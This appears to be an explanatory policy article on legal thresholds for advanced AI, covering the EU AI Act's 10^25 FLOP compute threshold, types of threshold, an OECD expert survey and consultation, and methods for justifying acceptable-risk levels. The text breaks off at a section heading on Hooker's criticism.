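# Criteria for Legal Thresholds in AI Regulation

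## What a legal threshold for AI is

A legal threshold is a point, fixed in advance, above which a law imposes additional duties or safeguards. Laws on advanced AI use thresholds to identify a small number of powerful models whose makers must test them and report to a regulator. Makers of the many other models have lighter duties or none. The best-known example is in the European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in 2026. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, like the models behind ChatGPT. The Act presumes that such a model may pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

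Thresholds exist outside AI too. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* introduces them with everyday examples, such as how many hot days make a heatwave or when rising water becomes a flood. Danger comes in degrees, but a company needs a yes-or-no answer about whether it must file a notification.

Without a threshold, a law would place the same duties on every developer. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain why that would be wasteful. Most general-purpose models are highly unlikely to cause harm on the scale of a whole society, so rules that covered all of them would burden companies and regulators for little gain in safety. Regulators also have few staff to spare. The EU unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 in July 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A threshold of 10^25 operations would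 exempt most start-ups and university groups, because Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that training a model of that size cost about $7 million in computing alone, more than most of them could afford.

Older laws sort companies in the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires an online platform to assess the systemic risks it creates only if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The number of users is a proxy for harm, meaning a measurable quantity that lawmakers use in place of the one they care about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that imperfect proxies have practical advantages because they are often easier to administer and communicate, and companies can better predict whether a rule will apply to them.

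### Metric, level and consequence

Heim and Koessler break the design of a threshold into five questions for lawmakers: which risks to count, which models could pose those risks, what measurable feature picks out those models, at what value of that feature the risk begins, and what to require above that value. The answers to the last three appear in the text of the law. The metric is the quantity or property the threshold uses, the level is the value at which the threshold is set, and the consequence is what the law requires above it.

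In the EU example, the metric is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The level is 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 53,000 A100s running for a week.

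Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, a model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with such capabilities is classed as having systemic risk, which is roughly a risk that those capabilities will cause large-scale harm to the EU market, public safety, fundamental rights or society. The provider, the company legally responsible for the model, must then notify the Commission within two weeks. Under *Article 55*, it must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

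The Commission can also place a model below the compute threshold in this class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

The three parts can vary independently. The European Commission's guidelines on the Act use the same metric at a much lower level, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The consequence is lighter, mainly documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A US executive order that is no longer in force set its main threshold at 10^26 FLOP and attached reporting duties to it.

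Critics of a threshold often object to different parts of it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, describes the EU threshold as a relic of 2023 that tens of models were about to pass, which is a complaint about the level. A critic who thinks training compute reveals little about danger objects to the metric, and changing the number won't resolve that objection. Others accept the level and the metric but think the duties are too heavy or too light.

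### Four types of threshold

Each type of threshold is named after its metric. A compute threshold, such as the one in Article 51, is expressed in training compute. Compute is useful as a metric because developers can estimate it before training starts, but it is only indirectly linked to harm. More compute tends to lower a model's error on its training task, lower error tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler stress that none of these links is perfect and call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

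A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. For example, OpenAI's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has a "High" threshold for capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm" and a "Critical" threshold for capabilities that open up an unprecedented kind of threat. Companies check for such capabilities with model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Capability is closer to harm than compute is, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that it is still a proxy, because a capability threshold does not specify how likely or how severe the harm would be. A model that can help design a toxin is more dangerous when there are more willing poisoners and weaker defences, but its test score would be the same.

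A risk threshold states the probability and severity of harm directly. The clearest examples come from other industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, the paper sketches a limit on how much a system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage, but leaves the figures blank.

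A red line marks a capability or behaviour as unacceptable whatever the safeguards. In March 2024, a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed several red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. One rules out any AI system that can make copies of itself, or make itself more capable, unless people expressly agree to this and take part in it.

These terms are not settled, and "capability threshold" causes the most trouble. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines it broadly, as specifying both a worrying capability and the safeguards adequate to it. The paper warns that others use the term more narrowly, for the capability alone, and treat safeguards as a response to crossing the threshold. Suppose a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon, but its provider has installed safeguards that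 reliably block such requests. On the narrow reading, the model has crossed the threshold, and the safeguards are the required response. On the broad reading, the provider can say that the model has not crossed it. A law that required companies to report every crossing would then cover this model only on the narrow reading. The narrow reading fits the scheme of metric, level and consequence better, because it keeps the safeguards in the consequence.

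Other terms also lack fixed meanings. Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 policy called its thresholds "risk thresholds" but defined them by capability, and Schuett and colleagues note that "red line" has no universally accepted definition.

### Filter and verdict

Two thresholds with the same metric and level can serve different purposes. One may be a filter, which selects models for closer examination, while the other is a verdict, which determines whether a model may be released. Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds should serve only as an "initial filter", with later, more precise tests determining which safeguards a model needs. Koessler and colleagues likewise hold that training compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead, and most of the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed that compute alone cannot show that a risk is unacceptable.

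An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether a threshold is used as a filter or a verdict. Suppose that 50 models lie above a compute line and 10 of them are dangerous, while 2 of the 5,000 models below it are also dangerous. If the line is a filter, the regulator has 50 models to examine instead of 5,050. Provided the tests work, it finds the 10 dangerous ones, and the providers of the other 40 have paid for an evaluation they didn't need. If the line is a verdict, the law bans all 50 models, four-fifths of which are harmless, and allows the 2 dangerous models below the line to be sold. The line is equally accurate in both cases, but it is sensible as a filter because it directs the regulator's limited attention without banning harmless models.

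When a threshold is used as a filter, however, misses are a more serious problem than false alarms. The 2 dangerous models below the line also escape the filter, unless the regulator has some other way to reach them. Misses can also result from developers' choices. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports four techniques for reaching frontier capabilities while staying under a training-compute threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and letting a finished model use more computation on each answer. The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP matters because it lets the Commission reach models that the filter misses.

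Heim and Koessler conclude from the contrast that, in general, the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and less final its requirements should be. A closer proxy can justify heavier requirements.

By that standard the EU threshold is mostly a filter. Crossing it creates a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that holds unless the provider disproves it. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider may argue, in the same notification that reports the crossing, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, and filing an objection does not suspend them. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider of that decision.

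Crossing the 10^25 threshold does not automatically keep a model off the market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, require safeguards, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* presents these as steps for cases in which technical talks with the provider have not been enough. Each step requires a separate decision.

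The EU threshold is more than a filter, however, because providers must mitigate risk and maintain cybersecurity as soon as a model crosses it, before anyone has established that the model is dangerous. Heim and Koessler can accept such precautions as long as providers may drop them once they prove unnecessary. They also suggest that the code of practice, which spells out how providers can comply, should adjust the required safeguards to evaluation results.

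A threshold that serves as a verdict needs both a good metric and measurements that people can trust. In UK nuclear safety, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", which is a verdict expressed in the harm itself. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions about releasing a model without determining them, even though risk is the quantity that everyone ultimately cares about. A red line is a verdict by definition, so it depends heavily on tests that can show whether a model has crossed it.

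### Six criteria

A threshold of any type can be well or badly made. Schuett and colleagues put a list of desirable qualities to 166 experts, and six of them serve here as criteria:

- A justified threshold rests on explicit arguments for why models above it would pose severe risks.
- A verifiable threshold is one where people outside the company can get the information they need to check whether a model has crossed it.
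- An enforceable threshold is one where a public authority can make companies do what the law requires after a crossing.
- A future-proof threshold changes periodically to keep up with the state of the art.
- An internationally harmonised threshold resembles, as far as possible, the thresholds that other countries set.
- A threshold that allows for uncertainty reflects the imprecision of risk assessment, for example through a safety margin.

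## How experts rated the criteria

The six criteria come from the first question of a survey that Schuett and colleagues published on 29 August 2025. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises governments on economic policy. They invited 379 people, and 166 (43.8%) took part. Of those invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts from government, business, universities and civil society. The other 111 were AI researchers outside the network, with a median of 2,250 citations.

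The survey ran from mid-September to mid-October 2024. Participants read definitions of the key terms, then rated 98 statements grouped under 13 questions. The scale ran from -2 ("strongly disagree") through 0 ("neither agree nor disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). Participants could also answer "I don't know", skip a statement or explain their views in their own words. Because the sample was small, the study reports only descriptive statistics, such as averages, and no significance tests were run.

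### The scores

| Thresholds should be... | Wording in the questionnaire | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifiable | outsiders get "necessary information to verify whether the thresholds have been exceeded" | 1.56 |
| Future-proof | "updated periodically according to the state of the art" | 1.47 |
| Enforceable | authorities can "enforce the actions that AI companies should take" | 1.46 |
| Justified | "rest on explicit arguments" for why systems above them pose severe risks | 1.42 |
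| Able to account for uncertainties | "reflect the fact that risk assessment methods might be imprecise" | 1.38 |
| Internationally harmonised | "as much as possible, be set in similar ways" | 1.14 |
| Quantitative or semi-quantitative | "expressed as numerical values" or as ranges of them | 0.62 |

The question had an eighth item, that thresholds should be "easy to communicate", but the authors give no mean for it.

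Verifiability scored highest of the 98 statements, about halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". The order of the top five criteria means little, because the first and fifth differ by only 0.18. That gap would close if 18 in every 100 respondents moved their answer on one of the two by a single step.

Harmonisation is more clearly behind in the ratings. Experts can also support it without expecting it to happen. In a survey about the world in 2035 by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, more than 80% of the foreign policy experts who answered expected AI governance to be fragmented (Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*).

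### The statement about numbers

The statement that thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative scored just over half as high as harmonisation. It also drew more neutral answers (32.2%) than any other statement in the survey.

That record holds for the number of neutral answers but perhaps not for their share. The published percentages appear to use a fixed base of about 161 people, although only 114 to 120 answered the later question on how many thresholds there should be. Among those who answered, about 35% were neutral on the statement that there should be more than two tiers of risk thresholds, and about 33% were neutral on the statement on numbers.

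The experts were ambivalent about numbers, and there is little sign of two opposed camps. The mean of 0.62 could come from a majority strongly in favour and a minority strongly against, or from many people who were mildly in favour and many who were neutral. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers spread around their mean, helps to tell these cases apart. Schuett and colleagues list the five statements with the widest spread, with standard deviations from 0.903 to 0.97, and the statement on numbers is not among them. If its standard deviation was below 0.903 and about a third of the answers were neutral, then at most about one respondent in eight can have disagreed.

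The scores don't show why the experts were ambivalent. The statement was about thresholds in general, so an expert could reasonably have chosen the neutral answer if they thought that a compute threshold needs a number but a red line doesn't.

### Where the experts were divided

Responses varied most, with a spread of 0.97, on whether "some thresholds should be defined in terms of training compute". The mean was 0.28, compared with 1.13 for capability thresholds, 1.07 for risk thresholds and 1.01 for red lines. Respondents agreed more with a limited role for compute. Using it to identify systems that need further scrutiny scored 0.68, and the statement that it should not determine on its own whether a system's risks are unacceptable scored 1.20.

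Much of the disagreement about compute was between private-sector respondents and the others. On using compute thresholds to select systems for scrutiny, private-sector respondents averaged -0.167 and the others 0.788, a gap of almost a full step on the scale. The gap was similar on whether open models, whose trained parameters are broadly available, should have separate thresholds (-0.417 against 0.515). Private-sector respondents also agreed less that a company should notify an independent public body when its model crosses a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.333), and that the limitations of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set (0.667 against 1.455). They were about neutral on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, which the others favoured (-0.083 against 0.697).

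None of the criteria appears in this list of sector gaps, but the gaps probably rest on very few people. Only 21.6% of respondents placed themselves in the private sector, and all five private-sector means are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests a group of 12 or 24. The confidence interval for the compute gap also appears to contain a misprint. It runs from -0.148 to -0.43, which excludes the gap itself (-0.955), so the lower end should presumably be -1.48.

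Researchers still disagreed about compute thresholds after the survey. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) found three positions in the research literature: compute thresholds are desirable if well executed; lawmakers should avoid them because compute is a poor proxy for risk; and they may be workable in combination with closer proxies.

### Why high scores settle little

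Respondents rated each quality separately, without having to rank the qualities or give up one to get another. Most of the qualities sound desirable, and few people would object to a legal threshold being justified or enforceable.

When a survey question involves no trade-off, respondents tend to call everything important and the scores bunch near the top of the scale, according to Mühlbacher, Zweifel and colleagues (2016) in *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)*. *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* examined the same habit in surveys about the qualities that parents value in children. Some respondents avoided hard choices by rating every quality equally high. Once the researchers excluded these respondents, the ratings gave results much like those from rankings.

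Ratings can still pick out strong favourites from a long and varied list. In *Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey*, Del Grande and Kaczorowski (2023) randomly assigned 36 patients and clinicians to rate or rank 41 proposals for organising heart care. Both groups arrived at the same top six and diverged from the seventh onwards. But Schuett and colleagues had a short list, and its top six scores lie within 0.42 of each other. The lukewarm score for numbers may be the most informative of the seven, because a general tendency to agree would have raised it too.

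Support was also weaker or more uneven for statements about arrangements than for statements about qualities. For some of the later questions, the table shows the most and least supported options among those with a published mean.

| Question | Most support | Least support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who should set thresholds? | Panels of stakeholders (1.08) | AI companies alone (-1.43) |
| Who should verify a crossing? | Accredited third parties (1.28) | Auditors with or without accreditation (0.46) |
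| What should justify a capability threshold? | Models of how harm could come about (1.05) | Risk thresholds (0.54) |
| What should justify a risk threshold? | Expert opinion (0.63) | The risks people accept in daily life (-0.02) |
| What should a company do after crossing a compute threshold? | Assess risks further (0.97) | Notify the government (0.65) |
| What should it do after crossing a capability threshold? | Add safeguards (1.23) | Pause if it has no adequate safeguards (0.83) |

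The drop is clearest for justification. The experts gave 1.42 to the principle that thresholds need explicit arguments, but no proposed basis for a risk threshold scored above 0.63. An enforceable threshold needs some agreed consequence, yet the experts were evenly balanced, at 0.00, on a statement rejecting strict rules such as a ban on deploying any system that exceeds a risk threshold.

Two people could give all six criteria the top score and still want very different laws. One might want to ban the sale of any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP unless the company has a licence. The other might want companies to notify a regulator if a model gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon, with no other restrictions on sales. Both could publish arguments for their threshold, open the relevant records to outside auditors, give a regulator the power to compel compliance,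 review the law every year and urge other countries to copy it. Both could also allow for uncertainty, the first by setting the compute threshold lower than the evidence suggests and the second by treating a model that nearly fails the weapons test as if it had failed.

A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP that is useless to weapon-makers would need a licence under the first law and face no duty under the second. The two people disagree about how much risk is tolerable and how heavy a burden is fair, and agreeing on the criteria doesn't help them with either question. The survey also didn't establish which criterion they would give up if two conflicted.

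### The public consultation

Alongside the survey, the OECD invited public comments between 26 July and 1 October 2024. Its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* contained six open questions, including how appropriate compute thresholds are, what other types of threshold would be valuable, and what should happen when a threshold is crossed. Schuett and colleagues counted 45 participants. Two analysts sorted the comments by theme and recorded how many people made each point.

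Compute was again the main point of contention. Twenty-five participants argued that it is an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 that a compute threshold can quickly go out of date. But 19 valued compute as a proxy for capabilities that regulators can use before a model is developed and deployed, and 12 liked that it is quantifiable. The criteria came up much less often when participants used their own words, with only six mentioning enforceability as an advantage and only three mentioning external verification. Most of those who discussed compute (26) wanted compute thresholds to complement other types, while 3 thought them sufficient alone and 4 strongly opposed them. The most popular alternatives were capability thresholds (19), thresholds based on how a system is deployed and how many users it reaches (14), and risk thresholds (13).

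The public consultation drew a specialised group. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the leading defence of compute thresholds as a first filter, took part in both the consultation and the survey. Sara Hooker, whose essay is the best-known criticism of compute thresholds, took part in the consultation. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from Cohere, the AI company where Hooker led research, draws on her essay and suggests that policymakers consider thresholds that adjust over time. Heim's and Hooker's papers were among the three that participants recommended most often.

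The 45 participants were also not all independent of one another. ACT | The App Association's *Comments of ACT* (2024) is a one-page letter from a trade association that mainly refers the OECD to the association's own AI principles. Its two signatories appear separately in the published list of participants, which has 47 entries. The authors count three people who took part in both the consultation and the survey, but four names appear in both lists.

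### Limits of the survey

Schuett and colleagues describe their results as suggestive rather than authoritative, and they have doubts about the wording of two criteria. "Future-proof" can mean that a threshold will survive technological change or that lawmakers will keep updating it. These meanings conflict, since a threshold that survives change needs fewer updates. The questionnaire specified updating, which should have limited the confusion. "Enforceable" may have been less clear. Some respondents may have read it as describing thresholds, and others as demanding new legal powers.

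All questions were optional, and participation fell from about 160 answers per statement at the start to about 113 at the end. The criteria came first, so they lost the fewest answers. The reported participation figures are also inconsistent, since 116 people completed the survey and 55 did not, which makes 171 instead of 166. A discrepancy of five people could hardly change the mean ratings of the criteria, but it is a reason to be cautious about small differences.

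The sample is a bigger concern. Most of the people invited already advised the OECD on AI policy, and 61% of respondents lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. More than half of those invited did not take part, and their views may differ from those of the respondents.

The authors also did not ask whether thresholds are a good tool, and acknowledge that the questionnaire may have implied they are. When they presented preliminary results to an OECD expert group in November 2024, participants raised this question. According to the OECD (2025), participants thought a threshold might suit cases where risk rises substantially beyond a certain value, as with speed limits, but might not suit others.

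The experts answered in autumn 2024. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argued that the gains from using more compute when a model answers threaten the whole approach of setting thresholds by training compute. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposed deriving common capability thresholds for misuse from expected harm, including a minimum threshold for cyber risk. The experts also rated enforceability almost two years before the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

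## Justifying where the line is drawn

The criterion requires explicit arguments that models above the threshold would pose severe risks. A regulator that has good reasons but does not state them has not justified its threshold. A parliamentary vote does not justify a threshold either, because it makes the threshold binding without giving any reason to think the models above it are dangerous. A justified threshold can still be wrong, because new evidence may undermine the argument for it.

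Schuett and colleagues describe efforts to justify AI thresholds as "still nascent". Researchers have suggested ways to justify risk thresholds but have not investigated them in detail. Much of the work on how AI could cause harm is not public, and there is often no clear reasoning for why a model past a given capability threshold would be seriously dangerous. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because a full argument for a bioweapons threshold would have to explain where amateurs usually fail, and publishing that could help them.

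### What needs a reason

Lawmakers need to justify the metric, the level and the consequence separately. For the metric, they have to show that it tracks danger well enough and can be measured in time. Capabilities are a closer proxy for danger than compute, but Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* that test results can shift with small changes in the wording of a question, and that a developer can reliably determine a model's capabilities only after paying to train it.

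An argument for using a metric doesn't establish where to set the threshold. Someone who accepts that more capable models are more dangerous still has to say how capable is too capable. Justifying the measures that the threshold triggers also requires evidence that they would reduce the danger at a reasonable cost. Little is known about this, and the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that it is still unclear which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities (a mean of 1.13).

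Lawmakers also need to justify which body makes the decision. Koessler and colleagues favour regulators because much of the harm would fall on people who are neither the company's owners nor its customers. At present companies decide by default, since they accept some level of risk with every release, whether or not they write it down. The experts in the survey were worried about companies deciding, and their agreement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds (1.54) was the second highest for any statement. They didn't want governments to decide alone either (-0.42).

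### From tolerated harm to training compute

Koessler and colleagues describe how to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. A regulator or company first states how much risk it will accept. It then builds a risk model of how an AI model's capabilities could lead to harm, and uses it to find the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. Setting a compute threshold also requires finding how much training compute models typically need to acquire that capability.

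Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country will tolerate 2 additional deaths a year from poisonings carried out with the help of an AI model. Each year 10 would-be poisoners use the model, a successful attack kills 50 people, and 1% of attackers would succeed without AI. If the model raises an attacker's chance of success by *p*, the expected number of additional deaths is 10 × 50 × *p*, or 500*p*. To keep this at 2 or below, *p* can be at most 0.004, so the model can raise the chance of success from 1% to at most 1.4%.

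Nobody can test real attacks, so the regulator has to base the threshold on something it can measure. Suppose that 5% of amateurs can complete the hardest laboratory step unaided, and that one in five of those go on to succeed, for an overall success rate of 1% (0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01). If the model helps only with that step, the limit of 1.4% corresponds to a completion rate of 7% (0.014 ÷ 0.2 = 0.07). A model then crosses the capability threshold if it enables more than 7% of amateurs to complete a harmless equivalent of the step.

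The same calculation shows which safeguards would be enough. If safeguards stop nine of the ten attackers from getting any help, the tolerated increase for the remaining attacker is ten times as large, so the completion rate could reach 25% before expected deaths exceeded 2. A model scoring between 7% and 25% would need those safeguards, and a model scoring above 25% would need stronger ones.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. With 40 attackers instead of 10, the threshold falls from 7% to 5.5%. A trial would need about 2,200 amateurs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7%, and about 31,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 5.5%.

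The step from harm to capability also assumes that the risk model includes the routes that matter. Koessler and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to build a complete risk model for a general-purpose technology, and suggest starting with a few key scenarios. The tolerated harm then has to be divided among those scenarios. US regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast), and later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If the limit for everything AI might do is 2 deaths a year, poisoning can account for only some of those deaths.

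Counting additional deaths, as the example does, requires a baseline, which could be a world without AI or one in which competitors already sell similar models. With the second baseline, each company could call its own contribution small because the others are reckless as well. Companies that set capability thresholds have often avoided estimating additional deaths by asking only whether a capability could cause large-scale harm. Koessler and colleagues point out that ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for example if would-be attackers have no access to the model.

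Converting a capability threshold into a compute threshold relies on scaling laws, the regular fall in error as compute grows, but Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some capabilities appear to improve abruptly and that larger models have done worse on a few tasks. Fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run can also add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more training compute. If the 7% completion rate first appears in models trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, better techniques could later produce it in a model trained with a twentieth of that, or 10^24 FLOP.

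This step has become less secure since 2024. In a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) reported that the correlation between capabilities and compute in the main training run had weakened, partly because newer models reason at length before answering and learn from data that other models generate. They said their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. Lawmakers could try to count the compute a model uses when it answers, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that the threshold would then depend partly on how people use the model.

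Koessler and colleagues describe deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold as indirect use of the risk threshold. In direct use, which is more common in other industries, a company estimates the risk of a particular decision, compares it with the risk threshold, and adds safeguards until the estimate is low enough. Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies rely mainly on indirect use for now, because evaluation results are much less uncertain than risk estimates, and keep direct use as an additional check in case a capability threshold is badly placed or out of date.

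Either use has advantages over setting capability thresholds by intuition. Expected deaths or economic losses provide a common unit, so a company can notice if it is tolerating, say, ten times as much harm from cyberattacks as from poisonings. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder to decide afterwards that an inconvenient estimate is acceptable, but it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack.

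### How much harm is acceptable

The figure of 2 deaths a year in the example was arbitrary, and a real law would have to justify its figure. One method is to use revealed preferences, meaning the risks that people accept in everyday activities such as driving. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, whereas the victim of a poisoning may never have used the AI model. This method was also the only one of the four in the survey that the experts did not, on balance, support.

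Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Koessler and colleagues found that many use the same limit for the risk to an individual, a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people. The acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, so a lawmaker who wants to copy a limit must first justify which one to copy.

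Part of the variation may reflect different attitudes to large disasters. The Dutch limit on the yearly probability of a nuclear accident is one in 100,000 if the accident kills 10 people, one in 10 million if it kills 100, and one in a billion if it kills 1,000. The limit becomes a hundred times stricter with each tenfold increase in deaths, whereas a regulator that cared only about the expected number of deaths would make it ten times stricter.

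Regulators can also survey a diverse group of experts about what level of risk is acceptable, even when there are no accident records. But expertise in AI or biology helps more with estimating the probability of harm than with deciding how much harm the public should accept.

Cost-benefit analysis is the most direct way to justify where a threshold is set, but few regulators have attempted it systematically. The main exception is shipping. Maritime regulators calculated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied the ratio to ships. Even this method borrowed from another industry, which they chose for its good data and excellent safety record. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need its own analysis because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry. Revenue would be a poor measure of those benefits because it may not reflect the value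 of a fundamental scientific advance.

All four methods involve value judgements, and a precise figure can hide them. Participants in an expert discussion summarised in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* made this point about probabilistic thresholds.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A single limit gives a company no reason to reduce risk further once it is just below the line. Many industries therefore use two limits and require companies between them to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In UK nuclear safety, a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 or more is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, so a safety measure is compulsory even if it costs slightly more than the harm it prevents.

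The principle goes back to a British workplace safety law of 1974. Critics say it is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. It also leaves the two outer limits to be justified separately.

Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), finds a similar structure in the EU's rules for AI applications. The Act bans some uses outright, allows high-risk uses if providers reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and leaves most other uses alone. But it gives no numerical limit for harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Teichmann observes that developers, standards bodies and regulators must therefore decide how much harm is acceptable, which is partly a political and ethical judgement.

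### Borrowing from aviation and nuclear power

The best-known numerical limit comes from US aviation, where the probability of a catastrophic failure must be no more than about one in a billion per flight-hour. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, so no manufacturer can confirm the figure with test flights.

Engineers can instead calculate the chance of failure from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose an aircraft has three independent control systems, can land with any one of them, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. The chance that all three fail in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. The calculation depends on good failure records for each part and on the failures being independent.

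Koessler and colleagues note that there is little data from past AI incidents and that researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about malicious actors and society's weak points. Developers cannot assume that safeguards fail independently, since an attacker who tricks one may be able to trick the next in the same way.

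The units used in other industries don't carry over easily to AI either. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators measure it per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest a period of 12 months, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so a yearly limit would not count it. US nuclear limits cover people within 1 mile or 50 miles of a plant, but a model sold worldwide can contribute to harm anywhere.

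The expert discussion that the OECD summarised, held at the 2025 AI Action Summit, included representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. Some participants said similar limits would be hard to set for AI because the most advanced systems are new and constantly changing, and because they have too many uses for anyone to foresee all the risks. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

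The reply answers the first reason well by showing that an industry can start discussing limits before it has a long accident record. It is a weaker argument for adopting a figure now, because the US nuclear regulator's safety goals date from 1983, about 25 years after the country's first commercial reactor began operating. The reply also doesn't address the second reason, since a power reactor has one main use and its accidents mostly begin inside the plant. The comparison supports using these industries' methods, such as breaking a disaster down into steps and estimating each one, more than it supports copying their numbers.

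### The origin of 10^25 and 10^26

The two best-known compute thresholds are 10^26 operations, in the US executive order of October 2023, and 10^25, in the EU AI Act, on which lawmakers reached a final agreement that December. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that none of the policies justified choosing these numbers over smaller or larger ones.

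Heim and Koessler reconstruct the reasoning behind the EU and US thresholds from the models each one covered. As of July 2024, developers had officially reported only one model available in the EU above the EU threshold of 10^25, Inflection-2, and outside estimates added a few more, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. No developer had officially reported a model above the US threshold of 10^26. The EU threshold therefore covered the most advanced models of the time, which already showed possible warning signs. The US threshold was for the next generation, whose capabilities would be unprecedented and hard to predict.

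The AI Act supports this reading, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. But this comparison only gives a reason to think that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP was among the most advanced of its day. To justify the threshold, lawmakers also needed a reason to think that the most advanced models might cause severe harm.

The American figure looks more like a starting value. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. It also set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler were unsure this made sense, because there was little evidence about how capabilities grow with compute in biology. The OECD's *Seeking your views* reported in 2024 that some people found existing compute figures "somewhat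 arbitrary", and that some policy documents seemed to treat them as stand-ins until capability thresholds were ready.

Lawmakers can adopt a figure already in use without justifying it again. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but covered a model only if the computing had cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million on optimistic assumptions, so a model could have passed the compute threshold without meeting the cost condition.

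EU lawmakers had heard objections to compute as a metric before they adopted it. In October 2023 Google circulated a lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, which called compute unsuitable for determining risk. The paper described two models trained with the same compute, only one of which had undergone careful data checks and safety testing. Google, which had a commercial interest in the outcome, preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars. But the paper conceded that such tests were "still very nascent", and this gave lawmakers a practical reason to choose compute.

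### Hooker's criticism

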